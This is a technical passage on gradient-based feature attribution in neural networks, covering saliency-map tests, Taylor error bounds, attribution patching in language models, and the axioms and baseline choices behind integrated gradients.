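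Adebayo and colleagues applied their checks to unsigned maps, but later work found that integrated gradients pass if the maps keep their signs.

These objections make the checks a poor way to rank methods. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, where its maps stayed the same even with every layer random. None of them supports the assumption that a map highlighting the object must reflect what the network has learned, which a single convincing map from an untrained network is enough to refute.

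### Large gradients and the features that decide

The plain gradient does depend on the weights, but it might still not be largest for the features that the network uses to tell classes apart. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with a method they called DiffROAR.

They first trained a network and ranked the pixels of each image by the absolute value of the logit gradient. They then made two new datasets. One kept the top k% of each image's pixels and set the rest to zero, and the other kept the bottom k%. They trained a fresh network of the same design on each and subtracted the accuracies:

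DiffROAR(k) = accuracy from the top k% − accuracy from the bottom k%.

A positive value means that the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the label. A random ranking gives zero on average.

Shah and colleagues used four image datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the values were positive. On Fashion MNIST, they were no better than for a random ranking. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the values were negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were better for predicting the label than those with the largest. The same happened with gradients of the loss, which depends only on the probabilities, so the choice of the logit does not explain this result.

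The results were different for adversarially trained networks, whose training images include small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Their values were positive on all four collections and rose with the size of the permitted changes. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, the values were roughly 10 to 30 points higher than those of standard networks.

Shah and colleagues acknowledged that DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, while the original network may have used other features. They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which it is known which part of each image determines the label. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other always contains the same uninformative square pattern. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none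 of their predictions, so they were using the digit.

The gradients of standard networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit in the top block of every image, the standard gradients also highlighted only the digit. They concluded that features from other images leak into the map, so when an image has its digit in the top block, its bottom block is highlighted too because other images have the digit there.

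They proved a version of this for a simplified dataset. Each input has d blocks, and one of the first d/2, chosen at random, carries the signal that determines the label. The other blocks contain only slight noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose loss gradient has the same size in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the rest. The gradient therefore shows where a signal can occur, but not which block holds it in a given input.

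A linear score shows the same effect. With s = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 and the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), only x3 contributes to the score, but the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The gradient is correct, since raising x1 would raise the score, just as drawing part of a digit in BlockMNIST's other block could change the network's output. But it doesn't measure how much each of this input's features contributed to the score.

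Adversarially trained networks also tend to give maps that look better, so for these networks, maps that look good also tend to be correct. We know this because the maps were checked against a known answer, and a clean map of an adversarially trained network does not show what a standard network is doing.

### A model of the data hidden in the classifier

Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change a logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing any probability, so the probabilities alone don't explain why the gradients of ordinary networks look like objects. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that these gradients follow a model of the data that is implicit in the logits.

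Suppose we read the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised probability density for images of that class:

p(x, class i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal to one. Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives back the softmax probabilities, so every softmax classifier allows this reading. If the classes are equally common, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

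∇log p(x | class i) = ∇fᵢ(x).

The logit gradient is therefore the direction in which the image becomes more typical of class i, according to the implicit model. Fur makes an image more typical of a cat, so it belongs in the gradient of the cat logit even if it doesn't help separate cats from dogs. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that the maps look structured because the implicit model resembles the true distribution of images.

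To test it, they made the resemblance stronger or weaker and watched the maps. Score matching is a training method that reduces the average squared distance between ∇log p for the model and for the data. The data's gradient is unknown, but integration by parts turns the objective into

average of [ trace of ∇²log p(x) + ½‖∇log p(x)‖² ] + a constant,

which involves only the model. The trace, the sum of the unmixed second derivatives, is expensive to compute, so they estimated it by comparing the logit at an image with the logit at noisy copies.

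They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, in four ways: with ordinary training, with score matching, with an anti-score-matching term that pushes the trace up, and with a penalty on the size of the gradient. To judge the implicit models, they generated images by following each network's logit gradient uphill and checked how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

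| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps became clearer with score matching and the gradient penalty, and were noisiest with anti-score-matching, as the hypothesis predicts. But score matching also lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, so clearer maps can come from a worse classifier, although Srinivas and Fleuret reported that other settings gave better classifiers.

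It is less certain that the hypothesis explains the maps of ordinary networks. The gradient penalty gave better generated images than score matching did, although it does not aim at the data distribution, so smoothness may explain much of their quality. The ordinary network also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, which a good model of the data would not do. Srinivas and Fleuret left open why ordinary training would align the implicit model with the data. But the experiment suggests how a map could look like a cat without showing how the network tells cats from other animals.

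### Deletion tests

A deletion test replaces visual judgement with a measurement. It masks an image's pixels in order of their scores and records the classifier's output as more are masked. If the map is good, the output should stay steady for a long time when the lowest-scoring pixels are masked first, and fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are masked first. The result depends on which output is recorded and on what the masked images look like.

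If the output is a logit, the test can measure something that doesn't affect the decision. The shifted two-class network from before has logits 2·x1 + 10·x2 and 10·x2. At the input (1, 1), setting x2 to zero lowers the first logit from 12 to 2, while setting x1 to zero lowers it only to 10. By this test, x2 is the more important feature. But the probability of the first class stays at 0.88 without x2 and falls to 0.5 without x1. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that the change in a logit equals the logarithm of the ratio between the implicit densities of the masked and original images. They recommended recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

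Srinivas and Fleuret followed this advice in their own deletion test, replacing the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's mean value and recording accuracy. A network that tolerates damage well might do better for that reason alone, so they also used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did better than the ordinary network's own. Srinivas and Fleuret took this as a sign that such gradients explain more. The result is also a reason for caution about the test, because a map from a different network can do better if it is good at finding the parts of a photograph that hardly any classifier would need.

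The network was not trained on anything like the masked images, so its output may fall because of the grey hole in a photograph and not because of what the hole covers. To address this, Hooker and colleagues retrained the network on masked images, the procedure that DiffROAR extends. Shah and colleagues report that several methods, including the plain gradient, then did no better than random scores.

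Retraining also made the choice of mask less important. On CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues got the same results whether they replaced masked pixels with random noise or zeros. Without retraining, the results were similar overall but varied more between network designs, especially when few pixels remained. However, retraining tests what any network could learn from the remaining pixels, rather than what the original network used. If every feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, any single feature reveals the label, and a retrained network does equally well whichever features are missing. The test then cannot detect that the original network used only one of them.

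Binder and colleagues masked regions with a blurred copy of the same image, so that it stayed closer to a natural photograph, and recorded the softmax output without retraining. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomisation checks. The choice of mask may have contributed, because blurring a patch of clear sky changes little while blurring feathers removes a lot of detail. This gives an advantage to any map that highlights edges and textures over flat areas.

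### Whether the maps help people

Another test is whether people do better with the maps than without them. Shah and colleagues cite two studies from 2020. In a randomised controlled trial by Chu and colleagues, giving people explanations did not improve their accuracy on classification tasks. In the user study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, participants failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

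These results are evidence about usefulness more than correctness, because people may misread a correct map. A wrong map could also help, for instance just by drawing attention to an object someone had overlooked. But spotting a defective model is one of the main uses proposed for saliency maps, and the participants could not do it even with maps.

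## Rate of change versus size of effect

A partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes with one feature, at one point. The effect of a change is the output after the change minus the output before it. The two differ in the same way as a car's speed at noon and the distance it covers in the next hour. The distance can be calculated from the speed at noon only if the car keeps to that speed for the whole hour.

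If feature i changes by h and the other features stay fixed, the effect is

Eᵢ(x, h) = f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x),

where eᵢ is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The partial derivative is the limit of Eᵢ(x, h)/h as h goes to zero. Multiplying it by h gives an estimate of the effect, and Taylor's theorem limits the error R of that estimate:

f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x) = h·∂f/∂xᵢ(x) + R, with |R| ≤ ½·K·h².

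K is the largest absolute value of the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ² between the old input and the new one. The slope can change by at most K·t over a distance t, and adding up these changes from 0 to h gives a maximum error of ½·K·h². Halving the step therefore halves the estimate but quarters the maximum error. For the loan applicant's linear score, K is zero, so the estimate is exact for a change of any size. If several features change together by a vector δ, the estimate is ∇f(x)·δ and the maximum error is ½·K·‖δ‖², where K is now the largest curvature in any direction.

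### A steep slope with almost no effect

The rippled function that spoiled the estimate of the distance to the boundary is a useful test here too:

f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2).

The function f(x1, x2) = 2x1 + 0.01 sin(1000x2) has gradient (2, 10) at the origin, so its slope in x2 is five times its slope in x1. But a sine stays between −1 and 1, so changing x2 alone can never move f by more than 0.02, while raising x1 by 1 increases f by 2.

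| Change in x2 from 0 | Derivative × change | Actual change in f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.000998 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0084 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.0054 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0083 |

For a change of 0.0001, the estimate is within 0.2% of the true value. For a change of 0.01 it has the wrong sign, and for a change of 1 it is too large by a factor of about 1,200. The error bound holds in all three cases, but because K is 10,000, the bound allows an error of up to 5,000 for a change of 1.

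The gradient still ranks the features correctly for small changes. An adversary who may move one feature by at most 0.001 should choose x2, which moves f by 0.0084, over x1, which moves it by 0.002. For any change above 0.005 the order reverses, because 2h is then larger than 0.01. Which feature matters more therefore depends on how far the features can move. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input is one remedy for such fast oscillation.

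### A flat slope with a large effect

The opposite failure is called saturation. Let p = sigmoid(2·x1), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the softmax probability for two classes whose logits differ by z. At x1 = 5, p is 0.99995 and its slope, 2·p·(1 − p), is about 0.00009. Setting x1 to 0 lowers p to 0.5, but multiplying the slope by the change of −5 gives an estimated drop of 0.00045, about 1,100 times too small. Although p depends only on x1, it is so close to 1 at x1 = 5 that small changes in x1 hardly move it.

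The second derivative helps little. At x1 = 5 it is about −0.00018, and including it raises the estimated drop only to 0.0027. The curve looks almost straight at 5 because nearly all of its bend lies closer to 0. Integrated gradients addresses this by also counting the slopes closer to 0.

Differentiating the logit difference, 2·x1, also avoids the problem, because the slope is 2 everywhere. The estimated effect of setting x1 to 0 is then −10, which is exact, but it is the effect on the logit difference rather than on the probability. Lowering x1 from 5 to 2.5 halves the logit difference but reduces the probability by less than 0.007. At a single point, the gradients of the two outputs rank the features in the same order, but which of two finite changes has the larger effect can depend on the output.

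### The choice of units

A derivative also depends on the unit in which someone records the feature. The lender's score has a slope of 3 for income and −0.5 for debt, both per 10,000 dollars. If the lender records debt in units of 100,000 dollars, its slope becomes −5 and debt overtakes income, although every applicant's score is the same as before. In general, if z = c·xᵢ, then

∂f/∂z = (1/c)·∂f/∂xᵢ.

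If we change the unit of x2 by setting z = 1000·x2, the rippled function becomes 2·x1 + 0.01·sin(z), and its gradient at the origin is (2, 0.01). The slope for x1 goes from one fifth of the slope for the other input to 200 times that slope.

The product of a derivative and a stated change does not depend on the feature's unit. If a new unit makes the change c times larger, it makes the derivative c times smaller. Someone still has to choose comparable changes for different features, such as one standard deviation of each. Gradient × input is also unaffected by pure rescaling, but it depends on where the scale has its zero, so a temperature gets different scores in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The problem of units is easy to miss with photographs, whose pixels share a scale, but it is unavoidable in a patient's record that gives age in years and blood pressure in millimetres of mercury.

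### What the gradient is guaranteed to get right

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) defended the plain gradient with a formal definition in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*. They call an attribution method locally qualitatively faithful if, for each input, there is some distance ε > 0 within which the signs of its scores are right. If a feature has a positive score, any increase smaller than ε must raise the class probability and any decrease smaller than ε must lower it. The reverse must hold for a negative score.

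They proved that the gradient meets this definition for every differentiable classifier. They also proved that for any other method that meets it, a positive score implies a partial derivative of at least zero, and a negative score implies one of at most zero. If small increases in an input raise the output and small decreases lower it, the ratio of the change in output to the change in input is positive for all small changes, so its limit, the partial derivative, cannot be negative. They concluded that every qualitatively faithful method is qualitatively equivalent to gradient scores.

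The proof shows that a faithful score never has the opposite sign to the gradient, which is a little weaker than equivalence. The gradient can be zero where a positive score is faithful, as it is for x³ at x = 0. The definition also places no condition on scores of zero, so a method that gives every feature a zero at every input is faithful too. Potyka and colleagues also define a stronger version, in which a feature can score zero only if small changes to it leave the output unchanged, but no method can satisfy it at a point where the output turns from falling to rising.

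The distance ε depends on the input. Potyka and colleagues give the example of an anomaly detector that outputs the probability sigmoid(x²), which is high when x is far from zero in either direction. At x = −0.5 the probability is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers it to 0.5, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73, so no single sign describes the effect of raising x. The closer the input is to zero, the smaller ε becomes. At zero the gradient is zero, even though x is the only feature. Potyka and colleagues accept that this violates Sensitivity, the property that a feature that can change the output must get a non-zero score, but they argue that an averaged score could also mislead by suggesting a consistent direction where none exists.

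For the rippled function at the origin, the sign of x2's derivative is correct for changes in x2 up to about 0.003. For sigmoid(2·x1), the derivative's sign is correct for changes of any size because the function always rises. Potyka and colleagues proved that the gradient's signs hold globally for such monotonic classifiers. But when x1 changes from 5 to 0, using the derivative at 5 to estimate the change in output gives a result 1,100 times too small.

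They treated size separately. A score s(x) is locally quantitatively faithful if the error of the approximation f(x) + h·s(x) to f(x + h), with h now a vector of changes, shrinks faster than the length of h as h goes to zero. Only the gradient satisfies this condition, which, as they note, is the usual definition of a derivative. The condition determines which score is right for vanishingly small changes, but not for larger ones. For the change from 5 to 0, a score of 0.1 per unit gives the drop in probability almost exactly, yet it does not meet the condition.

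Potyka and colleagues recommend the gradient for differentiable classifiers with continuous features. They attribute its poor reputation to discrete data such as words and integer pixel values, which can only change in jumps. Discrete data may be part of the reason, but continuous features don't guarantee that the gradient accurately predicts the effect of a finite change. It fails to do so for both the rippled function and the sigmoid, which are smooth functions of continuous features.

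The length of the gradient also has a precise but limited meaning. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, by a vector. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores a token by the norm of the gradient with respect to its vector. Multiplying this norm by a small distance gives the largest shift in the chosen output that a change of that length in the vector can cause. For the rippled function, the norm at the origin is 10.2, but a change of length 1 shifts the output by at most about 2.01.

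Liu and colleagues also found that the rate of change is uninformative when measuring how much a token affects the model's whole distribution over possible next words. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The divergence is therefore at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every token. The first informative term in its Taylor expansion is quadratic in the change. They built a score from the largest part of that term, which they could compute with a single backward pass.

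### Attribution patching

The scores in a saliency map are supposed to estimate the effect of some change, but for most maps nobody has specified which change. Researchers who study the internals of language models test a specific change when they use activation patching to find which internal activations (the numbers a model computes between its input and its output) are responsible for a behaviour. They overwrite one activation with the value it takes on a different prompt, run the rest of the model, and measure the change in the output.

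Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the example of a model that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right completion is "John". The output is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so adding the same function to every logit would not affect it. The experiment is to run the model on the altered prompt, insert a single activation from the original prompt, and record how far the logit difference moves back towards "Mary".

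Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order estimate. Write a for the activation on the altered prompt, a′ for its value on the original prompt, and m for the output as a function of that activation. Then

measured effect = m(a′) − m(a),
estimated effect = ∇m(a)·(a′ − a).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all activations at once. For every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda put the speed-up at about 30,000 times. (An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens.)

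The estimate applies the Taylor formula inside the network. It resembles gradient × input, but the change is from a to a′ instead of from the input to zero. The quantity being estimated is explicitly defined, so anyone can carry out a sample of the swaps and measure the estimates' error.

### How large the errors are

Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of single attention heads but poor for the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) and the first MLP layer (an MLP is a block that processes each token separately). This fits the remainder bound, because swapping the whole residual stream is a large change. The network also rescales the stream by its overall size, so whether a change counts as large depends on the rest of the stream.

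Other early checks were discouraging. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimated effects for connections between components explained only 27% of the variance in measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the measured effects were about half as large as the estimates on average. For one outlying connection, the output rose steeply and then flattened as the connection moved to its new value, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two classes of failure. For example, the estimates can miss effects when attention is saturated. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains, an attention weight α close to zero becomes large only after the score behind it rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, the score must rise by 6.9, and the initial slope gives little indication of the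 later increase in the weight.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated and measured effects in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts like Nanda's. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the gradient-based estimates and the measured effects was 0.006, so the estimates were almost useless there. Replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation raised the correlation to 0.956. This method passes the output back through the network by fixed rules, including rules that treat attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and choosing the rules takes some work for each type of model. The new coefficients are not derivatives of the model's output, so a score other than the gradient can estimate a finite effect much better than the gradient does.

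Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors more broadly, on 14 combinations of model and task. For each they took the five components with the largest measured effects and divided the mean absolute error by the range of the measured effects. They also tried two corrections. One adds the curvature term of the Taylor formula,

½·δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives at the starting point. The other splits the change into five steps and computes the slope and curvature afresh at each.

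| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The 7.4% and 68.7% are the lowest and highest of all 14 values. On the number-comparison and name tasks, the errors mostly shrink when the curvature is included, as the Taylor formula suggests. But on Pythia's name task, the change was so large that a single curvature term overshot and doubled the error.

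Zhang and Wang argue that curvature is the dominant source of error, but the corrections barely helped on the factual tasks. Adding up gradients at ten points along the path left an error of 63.9% for Pythia. With enough points, the sum should match the measured effect, so either the slope varies too finely for ten points to capture or curvature is not the main problem.

The estimate for an individual component can be less accurate than these averages. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by its estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Zhang and Wang propose flagging such cases with a reliability score, the absolute size of the curvature term divided by that of the first-order estimate. That head scored 1.32, above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components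 had errors that large.

A reliability score based on curvature at the starting point can miss large errors. At the origin, the rippled function's second derivative in x2 is zero, so the score would be zero, the best possible value, for a change whose estimated effect is 1,200 times too large. A strict bound needs the curvature along the whole path. Zhang and Wang approximated it by probing three points. Their resulting bound on the error that remains after the curvature correction failed in 18% of cases in GPT-2 and 5% in Gemma-2-2B.

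Taking the gradient at a different point can improve the estimate. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that gradients taken midway between the old and new values came closer to the measured effects than gradients at the starting point in most of the places tested inside the network. For the sigmoid, the slope at the midpoint of the change from 5 to 0 gives a drop of 0.066, which is about 150 times the original estimate but still far short of the actual drop of 0.5.

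The errors do not simply average out over many components or prompts. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that many components' errors had the same sign on a single prompt. This makes some of the error predictable. They measured a small sample of effects exactly and added the sample's median error to the estimates they had not checked. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the mean absolute error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

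Corrections learned from earlier prompts were less dependable. For factual completion, they cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% on two models, but for the name task, they raised it by 52% on one of those models. Zhang and colleagues thought the choice of components to measure had biased the correction.

Even an exact measurement of a swap's effect may miss a component's importance. For example, let f = max(x1, x2), with both features equal to 1. Setting either feature to 0 leaves f at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Attention shows a similar pattern, known as self-repair. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) found that removing the two largest attention scores together often had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. This happened in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending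 on the model and dataset.

The method proposed there, GIM, changes the backward pass so that the scores approximate joint effects. When Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with the effects of swapping one component at a time, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. Those comparisons didn't measure joint effects, so they are not evidence that GIM's scores are wrong for joint changes.

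## Dividing a change in output among the features

The effects of changing one feature at a time need not add up to anything, as the example of max(x1, x2) showed. Another approach starts with a total and divides it. Let x be the input to explain and x′ a reference input, the baseline, such as an all-black image. The total is the difference between their outputs, and a feature's contribution is its share of that difference. The shares a1, …, ad, some of which may be negative, must satisfy

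a1 + … + ad = f(x) − f(x′).

This property is known as completeness.

The shares are easy to find when f is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, because a change in one feature then has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The rippled function, 2·x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2), is such a sum. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1) it rises by 2.008, of which x1 accounts for 2 and x2 for 0.008, although at the origin the partial derivative for x2 is five times that for x1.

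For f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 2) raises the output from 0 to 2. The output stays at 0 until both features have changed, so whichever changes last seems to deserve all the credit. Resetting either feature to zero from (1, 2) loses the whole 2, so the two losses add up to 4. The splits (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) are all complete, and choosing among them requires a rule beyond the function and the two endpoints.

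One such rule is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could change, which gives (1, 1) here. SHAP, a popular explanation method, applies it to machine-learning models.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a rule that uses gradients. Integrated gradients moves all the features from baseline to input together, along the straight line

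x′ + t·(x − x′), with t running from 0 to 1.

Let g(t) be the output at that point. By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t·(x − x′)).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the sum term by term, we get

f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt.

The i-th term on the right is the integrated gradient of feature i, written IGᵢ. Completeness follows directly because these terms add up to the total change in output.

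For x1·x2, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) has x1 = t and x2 = 2t. The partial derivatives are x2 and x1, so

IG₁ = 1 · ∫₀¹ 2t dt = 1 and IG₂ = 2 · ∫₀¹ t dt = 1.

Gradient × input gives 2 to each feature, twice as much as there is to share out.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, interpret such scores for x1·x2 as areas. With x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, the score of x1 is the area under the path, and the score of x2 is the remaining area of the rectangle between baseline and input. The rectangle here has an area of 2. The straight line divides it in half, so each feature scores 1. The curve x2 = 2·x1² has the same endpoints but gives x1 a score of 2/3 and x2 a score of 4/3, so the split depends on the path as well as its endpoints.

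For the saturated sigmoid(2·x1), the integrated gradient between 0 and 5 is 0.49995, the full rise in probability, whereas gradient × input gave 0.00045. Any complete method would give the same result with a single feature, so the loan applicant is a better test. Her probability of repaying is sigmoid(3·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1), which is 0.731 at the baseline of no income and no debt and 0.993 at her actual values. The two partial derivatives keep the ratio of 3 to −0.5 along the path. Multiplying them by the changes in income and debt divides the rise of 0.262 in the proportions 6 to −2, so income gets 0.393 and debt gets −0.131.

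But clearing the debt would raise her probability only from 0.993 to 0.999. Most of debt's share of −0.131 comes from the early part of the path, where the probability is still well below 1. Integrated gradients solves the problem of saturation by dividing up the change in output over the whole path. The resulting shares are of little use to an applicant who wants to know what paying off the debt would do for her.

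Computers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5%, and advised checking that the scores add up to roughly the change in output. On the rippled function, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in 20 steps gives x2 a score of −1.66 instead of 0.008. The scores then sum to 0.34 instead of 2.008, which exposes the error. With 300 steps, the sum is within 1% of the right value, but the score of x2 is −0.009, which still has the wrong sign.

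Completeness also needs a condition on f, because networks with ReLU units are not differentiable everywhere. The 2017 proof was for functions that are continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that Cantor's staircase, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, meets this condition but does not satisfy completeness. They proved completeness for functions with a limit on their steepness, provided that f is differentiable at almost every point on the path. This covers common networks on most paths. It excludes max(x1, x2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the partial derivatives do not exist at any point.

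### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues could not devise an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or unnatural test images. They therefore started from axioms, which are properties that a good method ought to have.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero |
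| Sensitivity(b), or Dummy | A feature on which the function does not depend scores zero |
| Implementation Invariance | Two networks with equal outputs for every input get equal scores |
| Linearity | The scores for a·f + b·g are a times the scores for f plus b times the scores for g |
| Completeness | The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) |
| Symmetry-preserving | Two features that can always be swapped without changing the output get equal scores if their values are equal in the input and equal in the baseline |

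The plain gradient breaks Sensitivity(a) where the function is flat. Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids this, and with suitable settings its scores sum to the output, except for the shares that, according to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), biases and stabilising constants absorb. However, it breaks Implementation Invariance because it replaces derivatives with coarser ratios that do not obey the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

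Implementation Invariance applies to whichever output the user has chosen, so it does not fix the problem with scores computed from a single logit. Sundararajan and colleagues defined their function to have values between 0 and 1, which fits a probability.

They then argued for integrated gradients in two steps. A path method scores features by adding up gradients along a path, straight or not, from baseline to input. They first claimed, citing a 2004 theorem by Friedman on sharing the costs of a joint project, that path methods are the only ones that satisfy Implementation Invariance, Sensitivity(b), Linearity and Completeness. Second, they claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

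"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that an average over several paths can satisfy all the same axioms as integrated gradients, which uses a single path. The Shapley value is such an average. For min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole change of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller value along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. The paper calls the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

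Both steps needed correction. Lerma and Lucas showed that the symmetry axiom constrains the path only between features that start at the same value and end at the same value. For other pairs, the path can bend. They constructed a rule that uses a straight line where the axiom applies and a curve elsewhere, so it satisfies the definition without being integrated gradients. They described this rule as artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) instead adapts the path to each function to reduce noise, while keeping both completeness and symmetry.

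The first step failed because a path may double back. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a counterexample of this type, and a simpler one uses the function x1·x2. The path starts at (0, 0), passes through (1, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2), returns to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 2). It gives x1 a score of −2 and x2 a score of 4. These scores add up to 2 and satisfy the other axioms, but x1's score is negative even though raising x1 never lowers the function anywhere between baseline and input.

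Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that any method satisfying completeness, linearity, Dummy and one further axiom must be an average over paths from baseline to input on which no feature moves backwards. The further axiom forbids negative scores when the output can never fall along any such path. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are both averages of this kind. The theorem covers analytic functions (those that equal their own Taylor series near each point) and extends, with conditions, to ReLU networks.

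Singling out integrated gradients requires further assumptions, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer several sets of them. One set includes proportionality, which requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's score is proportional to its value. This idea comes from cost-sharing, where investors who pool their money divide the return by the amount each put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks less natural for features of a model. They combine it with invariance to units, so that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change the scores, provided the baseline is converted too.

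Another characterisation of integrated gradients requires that, for a product of powers with a baseline of zero, the change in output be divided among the features in proportion to their exponents. For x1^100·x2 with both features equal to 2, the change is 2^101. Integrated gradients gives x1 100/101 of it, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally. The proportional rule explains why x1 and x2 got equal scores for x1·x2 even though x2 had twice the value. A continuity condition extends the rule from such products to every analytic function.

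These theorems are correct, and they show exactly which axioms a user of integrated gradients accepts. They do not show that the scores measure impact under some definition chosen independently of the axioms, because an axiom such as proportionality is itself a decision about how to divide credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, and suggest that the more specific axioms indicate the contexts in which integrated gradients is preferable.

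### The choice of baseline

The axioms do not determine the baseline x′. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended one with an output near zero that also conveys a complete absence of signal. They suggested a black image for photographs and a vector of zeros for each word of a text, although no actual word has that vector. An output near zero is not enough by itself to identify a single baseline. For x1·x2 at the input (1, 2), all four baselines below have an output of exactly zero.

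| Baseline | IG of x1 | IG of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | −2 | 4 |

A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A black baseline therefore hides black objects, just as multiplying by the input did. Requiring the baseline to have no signal at all is meant to narrow the choice, but Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that an image of random noise meets this requirement as well as a black one. They noted that a black baseline may give cleaner edges, but that reason concerns how the map looks.

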